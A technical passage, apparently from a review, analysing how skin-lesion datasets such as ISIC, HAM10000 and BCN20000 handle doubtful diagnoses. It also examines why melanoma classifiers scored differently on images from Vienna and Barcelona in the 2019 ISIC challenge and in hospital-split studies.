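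The number of experts varies too. For unbiopsied benign lesions from Barcelona in the 2019 challenge, *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) lists unanimous agreement among at least three dermatologists as one of the accepted labelling methods. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues, who describe the same collection, mention a clinical diagnosis by two. The archive's data dictionary (ISIC, 2024) also allows a fifth method, one contributor's clinical assessment with no second opinion. Contributors can leave the method field blank, so an image may have a diagnosis but no recorded method.

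### Why biopsied and unbiopsied lesions differ

Doctors biopsy the lesions that worry them, so a benign lesion with a pathology report usually looked suspicious. In the 2020 challenge's training set, according to Rotemberg and colleagues, doctors biopsied 2,008 lesions, and 584 of those (29%) were melanomas. The other 31,118 lesions, 94% of the set, were not biopsied and count as benign by definition.

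Most of the benign lesions were never biopsied, which makes the set much easier than it looks. A program that could detect only whether a doctor had biopsied a lesion would rank every melanoma above the 31,118 unbiopsied lesions and tie it with the 1,424 benign biopsied ones. With a tie counting as half a win, its AUC would be (31,118 + 712) / 32,542, or 0.98. Among the biopsied lesions alone, its AUC would be 0.5.

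Doctors also consider the patient's history and whether the lesion has changed, so no network can perfectly recover their biopsy decisions from one picture. They biopsied 7.6% of the benign lesions in patients who had a melanoma in the set, but 3.6% of the lesions in other patients. Still, a program could get a high AUC on this set largely by agreeing with doctors about which lesions look worrying. Dermatologists already know which ones do, so a program would be more useful if it could separate the melanomas from the benign lesions that were also biopsied. The AUC on the whole set is a poor measure of that ability.

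The labels of unbiopsied lesions are also less certain, because there is no tissue to check. If one in 1,000 of these 31,118 lesions were an unrecognised melanoma, the set would have about 31 melanomas labelled benign, equal to about 5% of the known ones. Sydney required six months without malignant change, while Vienna required more than a year and Barcelona more than a year and a half. Shorter follow-up is more likely to miss a slow-growing melanoma.

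### What each collection did with doubtful lesions

Tschandl and colleagues excluded lesions with ambiguous pathology reports from HAM10000, such as "favor nevus but cannot rule out evolving melanoma in situ". A melanoma in situ is still confined to the outer layer of the skin. They also excluded collisions, where two different growths occupy the same spot, except those between a melanoma and a nevus, which they labeled as melanoma.

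The 2019 challenge used images from HAM10000 and Barcelona. Combalia and colleagues excluded borderline melanocytic lesions (growths of pigment cells) from both the training and test sets. Some other diagnoses appeared only in the test set, but these were not doubtful, because doctors could name them.

Rotemberg and colleagues included severely dysplastic nevi in the 2020 set and labeled them benign, although these moles have such abnormal cells and growth that they come close to melanoma. They coded only invasive melanoma and melanoma in situ as melanoma, and everything else as benign. Their list of benign diagnoses that can resemble melanoma also includes "atypical melanocytic proliferation", a descriptive term that leaves open whether the lesion is malignant.

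The visual check of the 2020 labels, which removed 2.7% of the images checked, may have taken out difficult lesions too. If the experts checked the whole training set, they removed about 900 images, more than the 584 melanomas that remained. Some of these images probably did have the wrong label, for example because someone had matched a photograph to the wrong report. But a correctly labelled melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole would also seem mislabelled to someone who sees only the picture, and removing it makes the set easier to classify. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues in Barcelona ran a similar risk when they discarded images on which the reviewers were not unanimous. HAM10000's check was safer in this respect because the team went back to the report and the slide when an image looked implausible.

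Researchers who download the data often filter it again. In *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head*, Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu (2023) trained a melanoma classifier on images from some hospitals and tested it on images from another. They dropped every image that the archive did not mark as "benign" or "malignant", such as those marked "indeterminate".

This rule does not explain which images were left. Their Vienna test group, like the one in *Robust Learning*, evidently contains only the nevi and melanomas from HAM10000. It leaves out the collection's other images, although diagnoses such as basal cell carcinoma are not in doubt. Either the archive had not labeled those images benign or malignant at the time, or another rule removed them.

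A filter of this kind can also remove a confirmed melanoma. In one ISIC record, a pathologist diagnosed a melanoma in situ. The newer diagnosis field contains "Malignant", but the older benign-or-malignant field contains "indeterminate/malignant". A program that kept only exact matches for "benign" and "malignant" in the older field would discard the image. It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues filtered any such records.

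| Data | Rule | Where the doubtful lesions went |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Exclude uncertain or ambiguous pathology reports | Out of the data |
| BCN20000 | Discard images when reviewers disagree about the diagnosis | Out of the data |
| 2019 challenge | Exclude borderline melanocytic lesions | Out of training and test |
| 2020 challenge | Code everything except melanoma as benign | Severely dysplastic nevi are benign |
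| Wang and colleagues | Keep only images marked "benign" or "malignant" | Out of training and test |

### The archive's "indeterminate" category

The ISIC archive allows lesions to be labelled indeterminate, as well as benign or malignant. ISIC's Terminology Working Group was set up because doctors and researchers vary considerably in how they apply diagnostic terms to skin images. Its list of standard diagnoses came from a Delphi process, in which experts vote in several rounds until enough of them agree. *International Skin Imaging Collaboration designated diagnoses* reports that 18 experts completed all the rounds, and that the final list has 362 terms under these three top-level categories.

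The experts had the most trouble agreeing on the indeterminate category. In the first round, a term needed agreement from more than 75% of them. Only 5% of the benign terms and 4% of the malignant ones missed that threshold, compared with 6 of the 13 indeterminate ones. These figures measure disagreement about vocabulary and don't directly show how often doctors disagree over a patient's lesion. But if experts cannot easily agree that a term belongs in the indeterminate category, two clinics may well use that category differently.

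ISIC's dictionary arranges diagnoses in five levels, from top-level categories down to detailed subtypes. "Indeterminate" has two branches. One contains melanocytic lesions whose nature pathologists cannot determine, such as the atypical Spitz tumor, the "melanocytic tumor of uncertain malignant potential" and atypical proliferations confined to the outer skin. The other contains actinic keratosis, which pathologists can usually identify. It is classed as indeterminate because it lies between harmless skin and cancer. A researcher who drops everything indeterminate to avoid uncertain labels would therefore also drop the actinic keratoses, and the 2019 training set has 867 of them. Dysplastic nevi are under "Benign", and the dictionary has no separate term for severe ones.

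The scheme was still in use in 2026. ISIC released version 2.4 of the dictionary on April 1, and the change it announced concerns body location. One record from Memorial Sloan Kettering, which already has the new body-location fields, shows a biopsied lesion on a 30-year-old woman's trunk. Its top-level category is "Indeterminate", and its diagnosis is "atypical intraepithelial melanocytic proliferation". The archive also keeps doubtful lesions from a prospective study in which doctors biopsied every lesion, including an "atypical melanocytic neoplasm" on an 80-year-old's trunk. Researchers can therefore find some doubtful lesions in the archive to test how a classifier scores them.

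Keeping a category for doubtful diagnoses does not help if researchers misread it. In *Multispectral imaging and autofluorescence photobleaching combined in a multi-head neural network*, Jumutc, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 ISIC images in three classes, which they call benign, intermediate and malignant. They matched the intermediate class to "other skin cancer" in another dataset, whose remaining classes were melanoma and everything else. They describe this as a match by level of risk, and say that the intermediate class in ISIC-based schemes groups non-melanoma cancers with premalignant lesions.

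ISIC's dictionary contradicts this, because it lists basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma under "Malignant". If the images followed the dictionary, the mapping trained the network to label basal cell carcinomas as melanoma and lesions of uncertain nature as another kind of cancer. For part of the training, Jumutc and colleagues used graded targets instead of a single right answer, with the middle class set to 70% other cancer, 20% melanoma and 10% everything else. An undecided melanocytic lesion is either a mole or a melanoma, so most of that 70% would be wrong.

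### How often pathologists disagree

Dropping the reports that express doubt would solve the problem if the remaining reports were reliable. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) tested the reliability of pathologists' diagnoses in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*. They gave each of 187 pathologists from ten US states slides of 48 skin biopsies from a pool of 240. The pathologists used an average of ten different terms for the same case, so the researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes of increasing severity. They compared each diagnosis with the consensus of a panel of experienced pathologists. Some of the pathologists also read the same slides again at least eight months later.

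| Class | Typical diagnosis | Agreement with the panel | Same class on the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly atypical mole | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderately atypical mole | 25% | 35% |
| III | Severely atypical mole or melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | More advanced invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

The study included a larger share of difficult cases than a pathologist normally sees, so these rates do not apply to routine practice. After adjusting for the usual mix of cases, Elmore and colleagues estimated that a panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses, find 8% too severe and find 9% too mild.

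The 2020 set labels melanoma in situ as melanoma and severely dysplastic nevi as benign, although both are class III diagnoses. Pathologists agreed with the panel on only 40% of class III cases, even though choosing one of these diagnoses when the panel chose the other counted as agreement.

Tschandl and colleagues could exclude a lesion as doubtful only if the pathologist had recorded the doubt. If one pathologist firmly called a lesion a mole and another would have firmly called it a melanoma, the lesion stayed in the data with the first pathologist's label. Excluding ambiguous reports therefore removes cases in which a single pathologist hesitated, but leaves many on which two would disagree. Which cases are removed also depends on how readily each hospital's pathologists record their doubts.

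### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions. Pathology and follow-up clearly identify 50 as melanomas and 900 as benign, and the remaining 50 are doubtful. A classifier flags 45 of the 50 clear melanomas and leaves 720 of the 900 clear benign lesions unflagged. Researchers who drop the doubtful lesions report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

Suppose a panel of experts then reviews the 50 doubtful lesions and diagnoses 20 as melanomas and 30 as benign. The classifier does no better than chance on these lesions, flagging 10 of the 20 melanomas and 15 of the 30 benign ones.

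| Lesions counted | Melanomas flagged | Benign lesions left unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases only | 45 of 50 | 720 of 900 | 90% | 80% |
| All 1,000 | 55 of 70 | 735 of 930 | 79% | 79% |

Adding 30 benign lesions to 900 barely changes the specificity, but the sensitivity falls by 11 points and missed melanomas rise from 5 to 15. A small group of doubtful lesions can have a large effect on sensitivity when melanomas are rare, as they are in most clinics.

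The result depends on how the panel would have diagnosed the 50 doubtful lesions. If it had called them all benign, the sensitivity would have stayed at 90% and the specificity would have been 78%. If it had called them all melanomas, the sensitivity would have been 70%. The sensitivity would have been highest if the panel had agreed with the classifier on every doubtful lesion, calling the 25 flagged lesions melanomas and the other 25 benign. It would then have been 70 of 75, or 93%. If the panel had disagreed with the classifier on every one, it would have been 45 of 75, or 60%. So the sensitivity on all the lesions could be anywhere from 60% to 93%, compared with the reported 90%, while the specificity could only be between 78% and 81%.

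The assumption that the classifier guesses on doubtful lesions may be too pessimistic, because the pathologists' uncertainty is about the tissue and the classifier works from a photograph of the skin surface. Lesions that are intermediate under the microscope plausibly also look intermediate on the skin, but a test set without them cannot show whether a given classifier classifies them accurately.

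### Whether to leave them out

There is a good case for excluding doubtful lesions, because training compares the network's score with a correct answer and these lesions do not have one. If researchers guess the diagnosis, some of the guesses will teach the network to make mistakes. In testing, a program could be marked wrong for calling a lesion a melanoma when another pathologist would have agreed. Follow-up does not usually settle the diagnosis, because surgeons tend to remove such lesions completely and nobody finds out whether they would have spread.

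This argument is strongest for training. A test set is meant to estimate how well the classifier will do in a clinic, where nobody can leave out the doubtful lesions. The doctor takes the picture before the biopsy, when neither the doctor nor the classifier can tell which lesions the pathologist will find hard to diagnose. Sensitivity measured only on clear cases applies to a group of patients that the clinic can identify only after it has decided whom to biopsy.

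Researchers can test a classifier on doubtful lesions without a reference diagnosis. The simplest way is to report separately how many of these lesions it flagged, which in the example above would be 25 of 50. A doctor would probably want most of them removed, so a classifier that flags only half is flagging too few, however the panel might label them. The researchers could also publish the range from 60% to 93% alongside the 90%.

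Another option is to have several pathologists read each slide and use the share who call it melanoma as the label. If 4 in 10 do, the label is 0.4, and a network can learn from that number directly. This is expensive, and the label still depends on who is on the panel. It also requires keeping the split votes. The Barcelona review required its panel to be unanimous, so it excluded every lesion on which the panel disagreed.

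STARD, the standard checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, is less demanding. Under its 2015 version, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results from both the test and the reference diagnosis. It also recommends a diagram that accounts for the patients at each stage. A study that follows these rules can still exclude every doubtful lesion, but readers would know how many there were and could calculate a range like the one above. Without a count, the statement that borderline lesions "were excluded" from the 2019 challenge is not enough to calculate such a range.

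### When clinics follow different rules

Leaving out doubtful diagnoses makes a classifier look better than it is, even when every source uses the same exclusion rule. Rules that differ between sources are worse, because the network can learn to treat the same lesion differently depending on where the picture came from.

Suppose two clinics have identical patients, again with invented numbers. Each has 100 clear melanomas, 100 doubtful lesions and 900 clear benign ones. The melanomas, the doubtful lesions and 50 of the clear benign lesions have the same suspicious look. Clinic A drops its doubtful lesions, and clinic B labels them benign. Melanomas then make up 100 of the 150 suspicious-looking lesions (67%) in clinic A's data and 100 of 250 (40%) in clinic B's.

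If the clinics' cameras differ, a network can learn to give suspicious lesions a 67% chance of being melanoma in images from clinic A and 40% in images from clinic B, although the patients are the same. If a panel would call 40 of the 100 doubtful lesions melanomas, the true share is 140 of 250, or 56%, so both figures are wrong. An in-distribution test would not reveal the error, because its images went through the same two rules. Adjusting for each clinic's melanoma rate would hardly help, because the rates in the data are almost equal, at 10% and 9%.

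The closest evidence is Jones and Glocker's relabelling experiment, in which networks learned one group's faulty labels separately if they could recognise the group. But the relabelling was random, whereas a curation rule affects one particular kind of lesion.

Clinics and collections in the archive follow different rules for excluding and labelling lesions. Researchers who merge the 2019 and 2020 sets combine one that excluded borderline lesions with one that coded severely dysplastic nevi as benign. Within the 2020 set, the Vienna clinic left out all non-melanocytic lesions, so any seborrheic keratosis in that set must come from another clinic. Contributors may also apply the same rule differently. Under ISIC's dictionary, contributors should choose the diagnosis most consistent with the pathology report. If a report favours a nevus but cannot exclude melanoma, one contributor could enter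 "nevus" and another an indeterminate term, and the public record would not show that both labels came from the same wording.

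## The 2019 ISIC challenge: the same algorithms on images from Vienna and Barcelona

In the 2019 ISIC challenge, the best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on images from Vienna and 58.8% on images from Barcelona. Competitors had training images from both hospitals, so the gap must have causes other than testing on images from an unfamiliar hospital. The published results are detailed enough to test some of them.

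### How the challenge worked

Combalia and colleagues gave the competitors 25,331 training images with eight diagnoses: melanoma, nevus, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesion. They describe the images as coming from Vienna's HAM10000 dataset and Barcelona's BCN20000 dataset, although 2,903 came from neither. The competitors ran their programs on 8,238 test images and uploaded a score from 0 to 1 for each diagnosis. The test set also included diagnoses missing from the training set, which the programs had to recognise as a ninth group, "not trained".

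Sixty-four teams submitted 129 algorithms that used only the image. Sixteen teams submitted another 40 that also used the patient's age and sex and the lesion's body location. These averaged 56%, compared with 50% for the image-only algorithms. However, they came from far fewer teams, so the patient data may not explain the difference.

Barcelona supplied 6,533 of the test images. The other 1,705 are exactly as many as the validation and test images of the 2018 challenge combined, so the "Vienna" part evidently consists of those older images. Some teams had probably competed on them a year earlier and could have adjusted their designs to them.

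### Scores on the two parts of the test

| Balanced accuracy | Vienna | Barcelona, eight trained diagnoses | Barcelona, with untrained diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 82.0% | about 66% (calculated below) | 58.8% |
| Median of all submissions | 68% | 49% | 42% |

The average drop from Vienna to Barcelona across all the algorithms was 22.3 percentage points. The best algorithm's AUC, averaged over the diagnoses, fell much less, from 0.981 to 0.907.

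The 58.8% almost certainly includes the untrained group, although Combalia and colleagues do not say whether it does. The best algorithm scored 63.6% on the whole test and recognised only 1.6% of the untrained lesions. Its average over the eight trained diagnoses was therefore (9 × 63.6 − 1.6) / 8, or about 71%. If it had scored 58.8% on Barcelona's trained diagnoses and 82.0% on Vienna's, Vienna would have to count for more than half of that average, but it supplied only a fifth of the images. Without the untrained group, the Barcelona score is about 66% and the gap between the clinics is 16 points instead of 23.

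The drop in the median from 49% to 42% also comes mostly from the way balanced accuracy is calculated. The typical algorithm recognised about 1% of the lesions of types it had not been trained on, and averaging a ninth score of nearly zero into 49% gives about 44%. The drop is therefore weak evidence of what the algorithms did with those lesions.

### Diagnoses absent from training

A standard classifier has no output for "none of these". It converts its scores for the eight diagnoses into probabilities that add up to 100%, even when the picture shows a scar, which is not one of the eight.

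The competitors tried several solutions to this problem. The best-performing team trained on extra pictures it had collected of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other harmless changes. Others used the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many diagnoses. But entropy misses unfamiliar lesions that a network classifies with high probability. If the network gives a scar a 95% probability of being basal cell carcinoma, the entropy is low and the scar is not flagged as unfamiliar.

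When lesions were of types the algorithms hadn't been trained on, the 25 best algorithms put an average of 11% in the right group, which is what guessing among nine groups would achieve. They classified 47.1% of these lesions as malignant: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues think the reason is colour, because basal cell carcinomas and most of these lesions are pink. The algorithms classified 44% of scars and 36% of inflamed skin as basal cell carcinoma.

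If a doctor followed the algorithms, almost half of these harmless lesions could end in a biopsy. The problem is smaller for a program that looks only for melanoma. The algorithms called 8% of ordinary moles melanoma, and the rate was about the same for lesion types missing from their training data. The exception was normal variants such as dark patches of skin, which they called melanoma 31% of the time.

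Researchers were still working on this in 2026. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) compares three scores for detecting lesions outside the four diagnoses its classifier knows, and the best was the energy score. With *z* for the raw scores, the energy is

*E* = −log Σ exp(*z*), summed over the diagnoses.

Converting raw scores to probabilities discards their overall level. Scores of 8, 2 and 2 give the first diagnosis a probability of 99.5%, and so do scores of 2, −4 and −4, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The entropy is the same in both cases, but the energy is about −8 in the first and −2 in the second. The lower raw scores suggest that the image has few of the features the network learned in training. The unfamiliar lesions in this test came from DDI, a set of ordinary photographs,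 so if the classifier's own test images were dermoscopic, the energy score may partly reflect the type of image rather than the lesion.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) uses a linear probe to measure how well a network's features separate diagnoses. The accuracy of a network trained on skin cancer fell from 0.62 on familiar data to 0.21 on broad categories of unfamiliar conditions and 0.06 on finer ones. DermLIP, a network trained on many kinds of skin disease, reached 0.36. Even DINOv3, a general-purpose network with no dermatology training, did better on the unfamiliar conditions than the skin cancer network. Training on a few cancers seems to have removed features needed to distinguish other diseases. These accuracies measure how useful the features are for naming new diseases, not whether a network can detect that a disease is new.

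### Crust, ink and missing pigment

Medical students labelled the test images for crust, ulceration, pigment, hair and pen marks. Combalia and colleagues then compared the 25 best algorithms on lesions with and without each feature.

| Feature | Diagnosis | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crust | Nevus | 82% | 35% |
| Ulceration | Nevus | 81% | 38% |
| Pigment | Nevus | 35% | 83% |
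| Pigment | Melanoma | 46% | 71% |
| Hair | Actinic keratosis | 56% | 36% |
| Pen marks | Melanoma | 71% | 53% |

The algorithms classified 60% of the ulcerated nevi as melanoma, and about a quarter of the unpigmented nevi and melanomas as basal cell carcinoma. They recognised only 34% of the nevi on the head and neck, compared with 84% on the torso, possibly because sun damage changes the look of facial skin.

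In Winkler's experiment, ink raised a classifier's melanoma scores, but in the 2019 test the algorithms missed more of the inked melanomas and called 23% of them nevi, against 13% of those without ink. Winkler and colleagues photographed the same lesions with and without ink, while the 2019 test compared different lesions, and doctors may have marked melanomas that were harder to recognise. The effect of ink also depends on which diagnoses it accompanied in a network's training images.

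Crust, ulceration and missing pigment are features of the lesion rather than of the image, as hair and ink are. Barcelona deliberately kept lesions with little pigment, so the algorithms scored lower on its images partly because of the kinds of lesion it included.

### Comparison with 18 dermatologists

Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 board-certified dermatologists, each with at least two years of daily dermoscopy, to classify test images online in rounds of 30. After practising on training images, the dermatologists gave 2,460 answers on 1,269 images.

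| Diagnosis | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Nevus | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Dermatofibroma | 50% | 33% | 73% |
| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% |
| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

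The best algorithm classified about 19 of every 30 images correctly, and the dermatologists about 16. Combalia and colleagues conclude that algorithms did better than experts in most categories. That is true of the top three algorithms, which were ahead in five of the nine categories, but the average algorithm was clearly ahead only on nevi and basal cell carcinomas. On melanoma, the top three led the dermatologists by 8 points, but the confidence intervals overlap. The best individual dermatologists were better than the top three algorithms at separating malignant from benign lesions.

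The dermatologists' clearest advantage was on diseases missing from the training data, though they classified only a quarter of those images correctly. The top three algorithms did worse on these images than the average algorithm, so a high rank in the challenge did not mean a program would notice an unfamiliar disease. The dermatologists worked from single still images, without seeing the patient.

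### Why scores were lower on Barcelona's images

About 7 of the 23 points between the best algorithm's two scores come from diagnoses that were absent from the training images. The other 16 come from the eight diagnoses the algorithms were trained on, and melanoma accounts for little of that. The 25 best algorithms recognised 70% of melanomas from Barcelona, and between 68% and 75% of those from the Queensland practice, Vienna's DermLite camera and a source called "external". The large differences are in harmless lesions, where the algorithms recognised 42% of Barcelona's benign keratoses but at least 75% of those in the Vienna part, and 43% of Barcelona's vascular lesions but at least 82% of Vienna's.

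A shortage of training examples cannot explain the gap on benign keratoses, because the training set had about as many from Barcelona as from HAM10000. Balanced accuracy gives these lesions the same weight as melanoma, so the overall gap overstates the difference for someone looking only for melanoma.

The results for moles depend heavily on why someone photographed them:

| Source | Melanomas recognised | Moles recognised | Moles called melanoma |
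|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 70% | 74% | 11% |
| Vienna part: Queensland practice | 68% | 73% | 11% |
| Vienna part: DermLite camera | 71% | 88% | 6% |
| Vienna part: MoleMax | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Vienna part: "external" | 75% | 92% | 4% |

Doctors had found all the Queensland moles in HAM10000 suspicious enough to remove, and the algorithms did no better on them than on Barcelona's. The MoleMax moles were mostly under routine monitoring, and the algorithms correctly identified nearly all of them. Results were the same for two sources on different continents but differed by 11 points between two cameras in one Vienna department. This is good evidence that the choice of lesions affects the results here more than the hospital does.

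The MoleMax row may also show a site-level confound. The training data include very few MoleMax melanomas, so a network that recognised the camera could do very well by labelling every image from it a mole. It would then classify almost all the moles correctly and miss every melanoma, which is the pattern in the table. Combalia and colleagues also attribute this pattern to the differing shares of melanomas and nevi. But the test probably contained very few MoleMax melanomas, and melanomas found during monitoring tend to be early ones that still look like moles, so the algorithms might have missed them even without recognising the camera.

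Differences between the images themselves can also change a score. In *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021) tested this by artificially altering images of 319 biopsied lesions from Munich, to imitate low-quality pictures and to make small changes. The alterations affected the results of all four networks tested. The lesions stayed the same, so the images must have caused the change. The 2019 challenge has no such control, because Barcelona's lesions and images both differ from Vienna's.

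Doctors' accuracy on a set of lesions is an imperfect measure of how hard the lesions are, partly because doctors do better on the skin types they know best. Poor image quality can also make a case hard. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) studies dermoscopic images that both AI and experts get wrong, and dermatologists who reviewed the images found that some were of low quality, mostly out of focus. Combalia and colleagues report the dermatologists' results by diagnosis but not by hospital. If the dermatologists had also done much worse on Barcelona's images, harder lesions would be the likelier explanation.

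Testing the hospital's effect directly would require training the same network with and without Barcelona's images and comparing the two versions on Barcelona's test set. Every team in the challenge had images from both hospitals, so the results can show that accuracy differs between sources and diagnoses, but not how much accuracy a classifier loses at a hospital absent from its training data.

### Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina

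Combalia and colleagues' 2022 paper does not provide that measurement. Its abstract describes test images from four countries that were not in the training data, but the paper gives no accuracy for any of the four. The methods section also states that the test images came from centres that had contributed training data, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

These images may be in the "external" source, which the main text does not define. If so, the algorithms recognised more melanomas and more moles from countries absent from their training data than from Barcelona, which supplied 12,413 of their training images. That would be further evidence that Barcelona's lesions are hard to classify, but it would not show that using the algorithms in a new country is safe, because it is not known how the external lesions were chosen. The best algorithm's 82.0% on "Vienna" would then also include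 images from several other places.

### Later tests on several clinics

PanDerm, a large pretrained network for dermatology, provides a check on the gap. Yan, Yu and colleagues (*A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology*, 2024) trained it on more than 2 million unlabelled skin images from 11 sources, 384,441 of them dermoscopic. They hid half of each image and trained the network to predict how CLIP, an existing network for everyday pictures, would represent the hidden part. They then fitted a linear probe to PanDerm's features for each diagnostic task.

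They split HAM10000 and BCN20000 separately, using 60% of each for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and used cleaned versions to prevent leakage. Each classifier therefore trained and tested on a single collection. The balanced accuracies were:

| Pretrained network | HAM10000, seven diagnoses | BCN20000, nine diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled everyday photographs | 0.653 | 0.592 |
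| SwAVDerm, trained on skin images from the web | 0.592 | 0.499 |
| DINOv2, trained on unlabelled everyday photographs | 0.701 | 0.575 |
| PanDerm | 0.807 | 0.662 |

PanDerm scores higher than the other networks on both collections, but its scores on the two differ by 14.5 points, almost as much as the 16-point gap for the best 2019 algorithm on the diagnoses it was trained on. No classifier in this table was trained on one collection and tested on the other, so a change of hospital cannot explain the difference. Part of the gap comes from the longer list of diagnoses in BCN20000, which separates seborrheic keratosis from solar lentigo, a flat brown sun spot, while HAM10000 puts both under benign keratosis.

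More training data does not close the gap either. PanDerm reached 0.665 with a fifth of the HAM10000 training labels, slightly more than the 0.647 it reached with all the Barcelona labels in the same experiment.

PanDerm's results also vary widely between hospitals on the same task. Its AUC for separating melanoma from everything else was 0.948 on 1,635 dermoscopic images from a Buenos Aires hospital and 0.761 on 8,984 from Memorial Sloan Kettering. The Sloan Kettering images include many lesions that doctors had suspected were melanoma, which makes the benign ones harder to distinguish from real melanomas. An AUC for melanoma detection is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the lesions.

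The journal version, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), also covers melanoma tests at seven outside centres. PanDerm had the highest AUC at all of them, and it led the next-best network by 4.0, 2.6 and 2.1 percentage points on the three sets of ordinary photographs. Measuring how much accuracy it lost outside its training data would also require each network's score on images from the sources it was trained on. In the same paper, clinicians' accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with PanDerm's help, but that comparison used the test images of the 2018 challenge, the easier of the two parts in 2019.

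*Out-of-Distribution Performance Analysis of Skin Lesion Classifiers for dermoscopic images* (2025) comes closer to a test in new clinics. It covers four older types of network, trained on public images to separate malignant from benign lesions and then tested on private collections. The best, VGG, had an AUC of 0.895 on images from the public sources and performed fairly evenly across the private collections. Accuracy still dropped markedly in some groups of images, mainly those whose patients' ages and mix of diagnoses differed most from the training data. An average over a whole outside collection can hide these drops.

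In *NeuroPlast* (2026), Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a small network on HAM10000 and tested it on BCN20000 without any adjustment. The network was built to try out a new mathematical component and was weak even on HAM10000, but it did much worse on BCN20000. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and its sensitivity to melanoma from 45.2% to 18.6%. By contrast, the algorithms in the 2019 challenge, which had trained on both collections, caught about 70% of the melanomas in Barcelona's images and a similar share in every large source of the Vienna part except MoleMax. Fogelberg's group had also found that a network trained only on HAM10000 did poorly on Barcelona's images.

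## A hospital split: validating on Barcelona and testing on Vienna

In 2023 Wang and colleagues set up a stricter test than the 2019 challenge. They trained networks on ISIC images from three hospitals, used images from Barcelona to choose a version of each network, and tested the chosen versions on images from Vienna. A network with standard training had an F1 score of 58.2 out of 100 on the Vienna images, and the team's own method reached 71.1. The improvement is probably real, but it is much less clear what either score would mean for a clinic, partly because F1 depends on the melanoma rate and partly because some of the "Vienna" images come from Australia.

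### Five hospitals in three roles

The design comes from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, in which a network has to detect tumour tissue in small patches. In the usual version, as *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes it, three hospitals supply 302,436 patches for training and 33,560 for an in-distribution check. A fourth supplies 34,904 for validation, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for testing.

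The skin version keeps the three roles but has no in-distribution check. Its validation images are the group "Barcelona1" and its test images are the group "Vienna1". The names match two of the ten sources described earlier, Barcelona 1 (40.4% melanoma) and Vienna 1 (14.2%).

This split holds out most of the archive's melanomas for validation and testing. If the groups are the same as in the ten-source table, Barcelona 1 and Vienna 1 hold about 3,960 of the roughly 5,460 melanomas, which leaves at most 1,500 for training. A low score in Vienna could therefore come from having too few melanomas to train on as well as from the change of hospital.

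Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a medium-sized network already trained on everyday photographs. They trained it for at most five passes through the data, without the altered copies of images that many teams add, and ran each method five times with different random starting points. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but they are not the best possible on these images.

### Why choose the model on an outside hospital

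Training produces at least one version of a network after each pass through the data, and researchers keep the version that does best on the validation images. If those images come from the training hospitals, researchers are more likely to keep a version that recognises which hospital an image came from, like the dark-corner network in the earlier example of a cancer hospital and a screening practice.

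The same problem affects methods that discourage a network from using the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. Most of them add a penalty to the training error, and the researcher has to choose its strength. The penalty tends to lower the score on images from the training hospitals, because the hospital is a useful clue there. A researcher who chose the strength using those images would therefore tend to pick a penalty too weak to do anything.

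The Camelyon17 results show how much the choice of validation data can matter. One version of the new method had an accuracy of 96.1% at the training hospitals and 72.0% at the new one, while another had 92.8% and 80.0%. In-distribution validation would have led to choosing the first version, which was 8 points less accurate at the new hospital.

Not every paper chooses its model on images from an outside hospital. *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification* (2024) did so for its tissue classifier, but chose its melanoma classifier on validation images from the training sources. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* deliberately chose its model on in-distribution images so that it could treat both held-out hospitals as the target, because a hospital used to choose the model is no longer completely unseen.

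Validating on Barcelona has its own weakness, which is the melanoma rate. Take two hypothetical classifiers:

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 at Barcelona's 40.4% | F1 at Vienna's 14.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 77 | 48 |
| B | 70% | 90% | 76 | 61 |

A is slightly ahead in Barcelona, where false alarms lower F1 only a little because melanomas are so common. In Vienna it is 13 points behind. If the team chose versions by their F1 in Barcelona, it may have kept some that raised too many false alarms to do well in Vienna.

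### The Nadaraya-Watson head

The last part of a neural network, called the head, turns the features extracted from an image into a prediction, usually with a set of learned weights, one for each feature. Wang and colleagues replaced this head with a vote among labelled examples, a method two of them had already proposed in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (2022). Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values* traces the formula for this vote to work by Nadaraya and Watson in 1964 and identifies it with the attention rule in modern networks.

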